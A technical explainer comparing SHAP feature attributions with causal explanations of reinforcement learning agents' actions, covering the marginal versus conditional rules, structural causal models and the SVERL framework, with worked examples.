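# Checking Feature Attributions Against SHAP: When Shapley Values Agree With Causal Explanations of an Agent's Decisions

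## What are SHAP values, and what is a causal explanation of a decision?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for scoring how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to a particular output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule for dividing winnings that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. SHAP is one of a family of methods called feature attributions, which divide the credit for an output among the input features by giving each one a number. Researchers who design a new way of explaining an agent's actions often compare its scores with SHAP's. Some say their scores identify causes. Whether agreement with SHAP supports that claim depends on what a SHAP value measures and on what "cause" means for a single decision.

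The agents in this report come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A state is a set of features, such as a car's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle for a driving agent. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action or, if it is stochastic, to a probability for each action. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why the agent braked.

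Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain: a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or one action in one state. Feature attribution is mostly used to explain single actions. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, ask why the policy selects the current action at the current state. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of a passenger in an autonomous car that has stood behind a truck for a long time. The passenger wonders whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, looking for a chance to pass, or dealing with a fault. Feature scores answer only part of this question. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such scores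 may reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives the payoff v(C) of every coalition C, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty one. The problem is to divide v(N), the payoff of everyone together. The natural measure of a player's worth is the rise in payoff when that player joins, but the rise depends on who has joined already. Shapley's solution averages it over all the orders in which players can arrive. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, player i receives

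φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to C. The first is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of C come before i: there are |C|! ways to arrange the players ahead of i and (n − |C| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind.

Four axioms single out this formula.

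- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each.

(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry has only three, because it words efficiency so that a null player already gets zero.)

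No other rule satisfies all four conditions because together they determine every player's value. In a game worth 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise, players outside T are null and get nothing, while the members of T are interchangeable and must share the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of games of this kind, so linearity fixes the values in all other games too.

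### From games to models

To carry this over to a model f and one input x, Lundberg and Lee treated the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. They began with a general form for explanations,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ,

in which z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. Six existing methods turned out to share the form, among them LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. Lundberg and Lee then asked which numbers φᵢ one should want, and set three requirements. Under local accuracy, the scores plus φ₀ add up to the actual output f(x). Under missingness, a missing feature scores zero. Consistency concerns a change of model: if the change raises a feature's marginal contributions or leaves them the same, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three, so any method of this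 form that departs from them breaks local accuracy or consistency.

The Shapley formula needs a payoff v(S) for every coalition S of features, but most models cannot take an input with features missing. Lundberg and Lee therefore defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. With no features known, this is the base value E[f(z)], the average output; with all of them known, it is f(x). SHAP values divide the difference between the two among the features. (Subtracting the base value from every payoff makes v(∅) = 0 and leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.) In practice, software draws values for the left-out features from a sample of inputs, called the background data, and averages the model's outputs. How to draw these values is a modelling choice, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the main options give the same payoffs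 only when the features are mutually independent.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Other models take more computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the SHAP values together by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for a sample of coalitions.

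### A braking agent, worked through

Suppose an agent brakes exactly when an obstacle is near and its own speed is high. Both conditions hold now, so it brakes. In the background data, each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Discrete actions cannot be averaged, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) observes, so the payoff here is the probability of braking.

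That probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 when neither feature is known. If only the near obstacle is known, the agent brakes whenever the speed drawn from the background data is high, which gives 1/2. Knowing only the high speed also gives 1/2, and knowing both gives 1. The two features can become known in two orders.

| Order | Credit to the near obstacle | Credit to the high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, then speed | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
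| Speed, then obstacle | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The scores sum to 3/4, which is the actual output, 1, minus the base value, 1/4. The all-or-nothing games give a second way to reach 3/8. The near obstacle alone adds 1/4 to the base value, the high speed alone adds 1/4, and the two together add a further 1/4. Each feature's score is its own 1/4 plus half of the joint 1/4, which totals 3/8. If the state also contained the colour of the car ahead, and the policy ignored it, colour would be a null player with a score of zero.

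Now suppose the obstacle is near but the speed is low, so the agent does not brake. The payoff is 1/4 with neither feature known, 1/2 with only the obstacle known, 0 with only the speed known, and 0 with both known. The low speed gets a SHAP value of −3/8, as expected. The near obstacle gets +1/8, even though the agent did not brake and would not have braked if the obstacle had been far away. This is positive because a SHAP value measures how much a feature contributes to moving the output away from its average over the background data, and across that data a near obstacle makes braking more likely.

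### Structural causal models

The standard formal language for causes is the structural causal model. It has endogenous variables, whose values the model determines, and exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. An equation for each endogenous variable determines its value from its direct causes and exogenous noise. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) models an agent's whole decision process this way. The next state is a function of the current state, the action and noise, and the policy is the function that determines the action from the state and noise.

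An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x regardless of what normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes modeling this by replacing the equation for X with X = x, leaving every other equation alone and solving again. Conditioning on X = x instead keeps all the equations and selects the cases in which X happened to equal x.

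The two can give different numbers for the same policy. In a variant of the braking example, traffic is dense half the time and affects both features. In dense traffic, an obstacle is near with probability 0.8 and the speed is high with probability 0.2. On open roads, these probabilities are reversed. Observing a high speed is therefore evidence of an open road. Since 80% of high-speed moments occur on open roads, an obstacle is near in only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of them, and the agent brakes in 32% of these moments. If someone instead forces the speed to be high at random moments, this doesn't change the traffic, so an obstacle is near half the time and the agent brakes in 50% of those moments.

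*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causal questions. The first rung, "seeing", covers associations, such as how often someone takes an aspirin when they have a headache. The second, "doing", covers interventions, such as whether the headache will subside if I take an aspirin now. The top rung, "imagining", covers counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in this very case had something been different. Wang and colleagues compute a counterfactual by first recovering the noise from the observed state and action, then setting the feature to its new value and recomputing the action with the same noise.

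Recovering the noise matters when a policy is partly random. Suppose an agent draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1. It brakes if U is below 0.9 when the obstacle is near and the speed is high, and if U is below 0.3 in any other state. If it has just braked with the obstacle near and the speed high, U must have been below 0.9. At low speed it would have braked only if U was below 0.3, so the probability that it would still have braked is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If the speed is instead forced low at a new moment, with a new U, the probability of braking is 0.3. A policy that drew a separate random number for each state would have the same action probabilities, but its counterfactual answer would be 0.3. Computing a counterfactual therefore requires the policy's equations as well as its action probabilities.

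### Three causal questions about one action

"What caused the agent to brake?" can be a question about the policy alone, namely which features its output depends on. We can answer it by holding the policy fixed and varying its inputs. This requires no knowledge of roads or traffic, because anyone who has the policy can feed it any state. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) draw the corresponding causal graph in three layers, where features determine the state and the state determines the action. For the braking agent in its original state, changing either feature stops the braking.

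Someone else may want to know what caused the features themselves. Say the speed was high because the road runs downhill. The agent would not have braked on a level road, but the slope is not an input to the policy, so no attribution over the inputs can give it a score. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that irrigates a crop. Humidity affects the amount of water directly, as an input to the policy, and indirectly, by changing the crop's weight, which is also an input. They distinguish three kinds of causal arrow: those the policy defines, those between features within a state, and those from one time step to the next. Explaining what caused the features requires much more knowledge. Wang and colleagues assume that the layout of the causal graph is given, and they learn its equations from records of the agent's behaviour by also assuming that noise is additive. An error in the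 assumed graph would carry over into the scores.

A third inquirer asks which facts were the actual causes of one particular event. An obvious test is to count a fact as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. When the agent brakes, both features pass this test. When the obstacle is near and the speed is low, the agent does not brake. The low speed is a cause of that outcome, but the near obstacle is not, even though its SHAP value is +1/8.

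The test breaks down when causes are redundant. In a standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock would have been enough to break it. The same problem arises when an agent that brakes for a near obstacle or a red light meets both. It would still brake if either were removed, but it would be odd to conclude that neither caused the braking. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory therefore lets other variables change as well. Roughly, a set of variable values is a weak cause of an event if changing them would prevent the event under some admissible setting of the other variables. With the red light switched off, removing the obstacle does prevent the braking, so the obstacle counts as a cause. A later addition to the theory, responsibility, grades such causes by how many other changes they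 need. None of the definitions so far matches intuition in every case. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) reports that Pearl regarded actual causation as a rather specialised topic.

### Why researchers measure other methods against SHAP

Researchers seldom have correct scores to test a new attribution method against, so they usually compare it with SHAP. In their 2025 paper, Nashed and colleagues partly attribute SHAP's popularity to its axioms, which fit common intuitions about how credit should behave. SHAP is also general, since Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs and so works the same way on a classifier and a policy network. The software is free and easy to run. Beechey and colleagues list six earlier papers that applied the SHAP package directly to an agent's policy and two that applied it to an agent's estimate of future reward. They object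 that this work assumed that features were independent without saying so, and had not examined what the resulting numbers mean for an agent.

The axioms support causal claims less than they appear to. They are conditions on how to divide a payoff once the function v is given, and none of them involves causation. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies them, whether v records associations between the features and the output across observed cases or the results of interventions. Any causal meaning a SHAP value has must therefore come from v. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, and that researchers rarely state the assumptions about how the data arose that are needed to interpret these quantities causally.

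That verdict seems too harsh if the question is only about the policy, because the braking scores came from an experiment that ran the policy on altered inputs. Even so, 3/8 is not the effect of any one change to the state. Lowering the speed takes the probability of braking from 1 to 0 when the obstacle is near and makes no difference when it is far away.

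## What does SHAP do with the features it leaves out?

The braking agent's scores of 3/8 depend on how the missing features were filled in. When only the near obstacle was known, the speed was drawn at random from all the background data, whether or not the obstacle was near. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the expected output given the known features, so the speed should be drawn only from moments with a near obstacle. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they estimated it as if the features were independent. The two procedures agree for the braking agent, whose features are independent, but they usually disagree when features are dependent, so "the SHAP value" of a feature can refer to different quantities depending on the procedure.

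### Three rules for a missing feature

Let x be the state to explain, S the set of known features and R the rest. Baseline SHAP fills in the missing features from a single reference state b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R).

Marginal SHAP draws them from the background data without regard to the known values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known values:

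v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

Baseline SHAP is the easiest to compute, but its scores depend heavily on the reference state. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. For the same man, being male scores 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if they code male as 1. The braking agent's scores also depend on the reference state. Its obstacle is near and its speed is high, and we can compare this with four states.

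| Baseline state | Score of the near obstacle | Score of the high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle far, speed low | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Obstacle far, speed high | 1 | 0 |
| Obstacle near, speed low | 0 | 1 |
| Obstacle near, speed high | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The four states are equally common in the background data, so the marginal score is the simple average of their baseline scores. For any model, marginal SHAP is baseline SHAP averaged over the background data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, see some use in choosing a single baseline. A rejected loan applicant can't change their age, so a baseline with the same age gives age a score of zero, and the credit goes to things the applicant can change. Similarly, a passenger who asks why the car is braking now, when it wasn't a moment ago, has supplied the earlier moment as a baseline.

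Marginal and conditional SHAP give different attributions in the variant where dense traffic brings both near obstacles and low speeds. A near obstacle and a high speed coincide in 16% of moments, so the base value is 0.16. In a moment with a near obstacle and a low speed, the agent does not brake. With only the obstacle known, marginal SHAP draws a high speed half the time, for a payoff of 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws the speed from moments with a near obstacle, for a payoff of 0.32. The near obstacle therefore gets +0.17 under the marginal rule and +0.08 under the conditional one, while the low speed gets −0.33 and −0.24. The attributions add up to −0.16 under either rule. The totals always match because both rules give the same payoff when no features are known and when all of them are.

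Papers also call marginal SHAP "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional SHAP "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the set of feature combinations that occur in real data. A further variant draws each missing feature separately from its own column of the data, which also breaks the dependence among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this changes even the base value. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often, the average of x₁x₂ is 1/2, but drawing the two separately gives 1/4. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest, although it is the least realistic of those built from the data.

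### A copied feature

The clearest case is a policy that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where x₂ always equals x₁. Both features have a mean of 0 and a current value of 1.

| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, learning x₂ never changes the payoff, so the scores are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, learning x₂ before x₁ reveals x₁ and raises the payoff from 0 to 1, while learning it after x₁ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2. Conditional SHAP therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the policy never reads.

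Conditional SHAP can credit x₂ without breaching the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to players in the game v, and x₂ contributes to the value in the conditional game. Sundararajan and Najmi propose a separate axiom about the model, called Dummy: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature scores zero. Baseline and marginal SHAP satisfy Dummy, but conditional SHAP does not. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. Seven of its ten features had a coefficient of zero, and conditional SHAP gave all seven some credit.

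They conclude that the Shapley value's uniqueness means little for model explanation while the choice of game stays open. They also prove that baseline SHAP is the only method that meets Dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further conditions on the model itself: rescaling a feature must not change the scores, and if the output rises with a feature, that feature's score must rise too. This settles more than the original theorem did, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

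*Null importance* (2026) points out that a score of zero also means different things under the different rules. Even under the marginal rule, a zero score does not prove that the policy ignores the feature, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the average.

### When the policy is linear

Suppose the policy's output is a weighted sum, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and let μⱼ be the mean of feature j in the background data. Under the marginal rule each known feature contributes βⱼxⱼ to the payoff and each missing one contributes βⱼμⱼ. When feature i becomes known, one term changes from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ and the others stay as they were. The marginal contribution is the same in every order, so

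φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

This is the formula given earlier for independent features. For marginal SHAP, it holds no matter how strongly the features depend on each other, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

Sarpong and Commey describe marginal SHAP as measuring how the output would change if someone intervened to set the feature to its baseline value. This is exactly right for a linear policy if the baseline value is the background mean, but the braking agent's value of 3/8 can't be interpreted this way. Most policies with discrete actions also convert scores into probabilities in a final step, so the probabilities are not linear in the features even when the scores are.

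The formula shows how the scores depend on the background data. Even a feature with a large coefficient scores zero when its value equals its mean. If the coefficient on speed is positive, a speed of 60 km/h gets a positive score against city driving and a negative one against motorway driving. Sundararajan and Najmi regard a related result as a defect. For f = x₁ + x₂ with both features equal to 2, the scores differ if the features have different means, although the function treats them alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that this makes intuitive sense because the value farther from its mean does more to move the output away from its average.

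Conditional SHAP has no such simple form. If the two features in the copying example are instead jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. The unused feature's credit grows linearly with the correlation, from 0 at ρ = 0 to 1/2 at ρ = 1.

### The case for marginal SHAP

Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal rule as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues argue that it was the right quantity all along, and that efforts to replace it with better estimates of the conditional one are a step backwards. Their argument separates the true features of an object from the numbers that enter the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but someone with access to the computer can overwrite the numbers. Overwriting the inputs in S leaves the others as they were, with their usual joint distribution. Hence

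E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where Y is the algorithm's output. The right-hand side is the marginal payoff. The only causal knowledge this takes is that the inputs determine the output.

Conditioning, by contrast, uses what the known features indicate about the missing ones, such as what a high speed indicated about obstacles in the traffic example. The change in the expected output then combines the influence of several features.

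I find no gap in this argument as a claim about the policy, but its scope is narrow. Telling the car's computer that the speed is high changes only that input, while pressing the accelerator would also shorten the distance to the obstacle a second later. Chen, Covert and colleagues avoid the name "interventional" for this reason. Causal Shapley values are meant to include such knock-on effects, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that they reduce to marginal SHAP when the features are dependent only through a common cause.

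### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that ignoring dependence between features can produce badly wrong explanations, even of a linear model. They simulated data for which they could compute conditional SHAP accurately, and measured how far other methods differed from it. With ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, Kernel SHAP was off by 1.18 on average and their best method by 0.20. They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most according to their method and lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP.

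These results show how much marginal and conditional SHAP can differ, but not which is correct, because error was measured as distance from conditional SHAP. Janzing and colleagues made the opposite choice in their experiments, taking βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct score for a linear function. Marginal SHAP gives that score by definition, so it was bound to be rated more accurate.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared the two formulas using a standard that favours neither in advance. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five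 features. Marginal SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. The marginal rule puts features from points with hidden value 0 into points with hidden value 1, which creates new outliers that the detector flags.

Marginal SHAP evaluates the policy on such spliced inputs, which can affect the scores even when the policy behaves well on real ones. In the copying example, the policies x₁ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ choose the same action in every state that can occur, because the two features are always equal. Conditional SHAP gives both policies the scores (1/2, 1/2). Marginal SHAP gives (1, 0) to the first and (3, −2) to the second, and these scores differ only because it evaluates the policies on states that never occur.

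Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to stop responding to the input for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, yet the marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. The zero correctly indicates that changing only the entry for sex would leave the new network's output the same. But it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still track sex through other features.

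### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. Their first case is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, and set the features to their means one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. As they acknowledge, this follows from the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the output falls when feature i is reset to its mean. Conditional SHAP gives some of the credit to features whose resetting doesn't change the output.

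In the second case, the model is used only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because a gene that the Lasso had dropped could still receive credit through genes correlated with it. Marginal SHAP also recovered more of the 40 when they replaced the Lasso with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that regression took seconds, while preparing the conditional estimates took six hours.

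For the causal question about the policy alone, conditional SHAP is therefore the version that needs justifying. It measures what a feature reveals about the action, which is useful for finding proxies. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches a perfect fit to the data, its conditional payoffs approach the true probability of the outcome given the known features. At that point, the scores describe the data and no longer depend on the particular model.

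### The cost of conditioning

Conditional SHAP requires the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. The obvious way to estimate this is to average over the background rows that match the known values, but hardly any rows match when features are continuous. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case, in which no other row shares any value with the state being explained. The first feature to become known then identifies the state, so it receives the whole difference between the policy's output for that state and the base value. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of how the policy uses it. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

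Every remedy adds an assumption. Some methods count nearby rows as matches, which requires a measure of closeness, and others assume that the features are jointly normal. Others train a second neural network to generate the missing features or to predict the payoff directly. Aas and colleagues found that weighting nearby rows worked well with up to about three known features and that normal distributions did better beyond that, so they combined the two. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables of data. The marginal rule doesn't need these methods, because a random sample of background rows gives an unbiased estimate of each payoff.

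### Where the dispute stands

The dispute remains open. *shapr* (2025), which describes a conditional SHAP package, argues that a model's output at implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favors conditional SHAP, arguing that the alternatives put too much weight on the model's algebra. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts that marginal SHAP has a principled causal interpretation, but develops confidence intervals for conditional SHAP. It also notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision-tree models, use marginal SHAP by default.

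Some researchers look for a rule in between. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional payoff but limits the influence of inputs far from the data. *RelShap* (2026) accounts only for known dependencies that run from one feature to another. In its example, the output is αx₁ + βx₂, and x₁ determines x₂ but not the other way round. Knowing x₁ therefore also fills in x₂, so half of x₂'s marginal score moves to x₁. This avoids the impossible combinations that arise when x₁ is known and x₂ is drawn at random, but x₁ now receives credit for the policy's use of x₂.

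Sarpong and Commey ask only that papers name the version of SHAP they compute. The version matters to anyone who checks other attribution methods against SHAP. In the copied-feature example, a method that returned (1/2, 1/2) would match conditional SHAP exactly but differ from marginal SHAP by half the total credit.

### Impossible states for an agent

Agents often observe the same fact in several forms. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, trained a robot arm to move a lever. Its state includes its joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distance from its gripper to the lever, both of which give a good deal of information about the gripper's position. When Kernel SHAP combines the joint angles from one moment with the distances from another, the resulting state can imply two different gripper positions. The policy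 network still returns an action for that state, although it was not trained on states like it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mainly uses the conditional rule. When only some features are known, this rule averages an action's probability over the states that match them, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Of all policies that use only those features, the resulting policy is closest to the original in mean squared error. Because of the weighting, the SHAP scores also depend on how the agent usually behaves. For example, an agent that slows down well before every obstacle is seldom near one at high speed. A near obstacle is therefore evidence of low speed, and conditional SHAP takes this into account when it divides credit between distance and speed.

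## Should the agent's action, its value estimate or its return be explained?

Two attribution methods can fill in missing features the same way and still disagree because they explain different outputs. A driving agent's networks may produce an action, a score or probability for every action, and an estimate of future reward. The agent then earns some actual reward. Any of these can be the payoff of a Shapley game, and a feature with a positive attribution in one game can have a negative attribution in another.

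The payoff can be the action itself when the action is a number, such as a car's acceleration or the torque on a robot's joint. When actions are labels, the usual payoff is the probability of one action, as in the braking example. Averaging the labels' numeric codes can be misleading. If software codes left as 0, straight on as 1 and right as 2, an agent that turns left half the time and right half the time has an average action of 1, the code for "straight on".

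Many policy networks compute a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. A feature that raises every action's score by the same amount therefore gets credit for the score of braking but, under the marginal rule, none for the probability of braking.

A value estimate is a forecast of the total reward an agent will collect. V(s) is the forecast from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the forecast if the agent first takes action a in that state. Some agents have no separate policy network and choose the action with the highest Q, which makes Q a convenient output to explain with SHAP. The return is the total reward the agent actually collects, often with later rewards counting for less.

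### Three games for one state

Beechey and colleagues proposed the SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) framework in 2023. In their 2025 extension, they distinguish three things to explain, which they call behaviour, predictions and outcomes. The players are the features of the current state s in all three cases, but the payoff is different in each.

| Target | Payoff when only the features in C are known |
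|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average probability of action a over the states that match s on C |
| Prediction | Average value estimate over the same states |
| Outcome | Expected return from s if the agent acts on C alone whenever it is in s, and on full information in every other state |

Both averages use the conditional rule. When the agent acts on C alone, it draws its action from the probabilities in the behaviour game. If actions are numbers, that game uses the expected action instead of the probability.

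Beechey and colleagues illustrate the games with a car that reads a road sign at each of two junctions. The first sign points right and gives the distance to the destination as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by an equally long route. A wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

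If neither feature is known, the car is equally likely to be at either junction. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction.

| Payoff at the first junction | Neither known | One known | Both known | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The sign makes a right turn more likely, lowers the forecast and does not change the return. At the second junction, a car that knows neither feature turns the wrong way half the time and earns 4 on average. If it knows either one, it earns 9, so each feature has a Shapley value of +2.5 for the return.

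Distance gets as much credit as direction, although a car that only follows arrows never uses distance. This is the copied-feature problem again. The marginal rule would give direction the full 0.5 for turning right and distance nothing.

The outcome scores are closely related to the behaviour scores. If the agent never returns to s, the payoff of the outcome game is the probability of each action times the return that follows it, summed over the actions. By linearity, a feature's outcome score is then

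Σₐ Q(s, a) × (the feature's behaviour score for action a),

where Q(s, a) is the true expected return. At the second junction, direction scores +0.25 for turning left and −0.25 for turning right, which gives 9 × 0.25 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 2.5. With only two actions, the outcome score is simply the behaviour score times the difference in return between them. At the first junction that difference is zero.

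The braking agent's scores can also have opposite signs. Suppose the reward is −1 for braking, −10 for failing to brake when the obstacle is near and the speed is high, and 0 otherwise. The near obstacle's behaviour score for braking is 3/8, as before. Its outcome score is 9 × 3/8, or about +3.4, because the agent is more likely to avoid the crash when it observes the obstacle. Its prediction score is −3/8, because the value estimate is −1 in this state and 0 in the other three. None of these scores equals the reward of 1 that the agent would gain if someone removed the obstacle.

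Beechey and colleagues found a similar difference in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the secret code is AA, AB, BA or BB. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue's attribution is positive for the agent's next guess and for its return, but negative for its value estimate, because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

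### Were earlier uses of SHAP wrong?

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues call earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". They object mainly to applying SHAP to a value estimate and treating the scores as an explanation of what the agent does or how well it does it. An agent that could not observe a feature would often act differently and earn a different return. The value estimate leaves this out because it always predicts the return of an agent that acts on full information.

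The problem appears in a small grid where the best move is always north. Q(s, north) is 8 in the two cells with y = 1 and 9 in the two cells with y = 2. In a cell with y = 1, learning y lowers the value estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is known, so y's Shapley value is −0.5. Yet hiding y from the agent would change neither its move nor its return.

The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every state. Every square therefore scores zero, even when the agent has to block a line that the opponent is about to complete. In those states, the outcome game gives the highest scores to the opponent's two squares in that line.

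The 2025 paper argues that applying SHAP to a policy is incomplete because it leaves out performance. In one cell of another grid, x contributes more than y to the probability of moving north, the best move. But x and y contribute equally to the return, because knowing x also makes the worst move, east, more likely. The paper also criticises an earlier study of traffic signals for not specifying the distribution behind its averages.

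The word "incorrect" fits the interpretation of SHAP values better than the values themselves. The 2025 extension by Beechey and colleagues treats SHAP on a value estimate as the marginal version of its prediction game, which correctly explains what changes the forecast. Policy attributions are incomplete only for someone who wants to know about performance. A passenger who asks why the car turned right doesn't need to know that a left turn would have been just as good. SVERL's scores have limits too, and Beechey and colleagues warn that these scores do not reveal causal mechanisms. The largest game for which they computed exact scores, a version of Minesweeper, has about 175,000 states, and they only outline approximations for larger problems.

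### A reward that points to the wrong feature

An example in the appendix of Wang and colleagues shows how far explanations of the action and the value can diverge. The state has two features, S₁ and S₂, each between −1 and 1. The agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1, receives the reward

100·S₂ + a·S₁,

and the episode ends. Since a multiplies only S₁, the best choice is 1 when S₁ is positive and −1 when it is negative. S₂ determines most of the reward but has no bearing on the choice.

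Wang and colleagues measure a feature's importance by changing it by a small amount δ and dividing the resulting change in the output by δ. Their method also uses a causal model to update the other features, but this makes no difference here. When the output is Q, S₂ has an importance of 100 and S₁ has an importance of at most 1. When the output is the action, S₂ has zero importance. S₁ has an importance of 2/δ if the change takes it across zero, because the action then jumps between −1 and 1.

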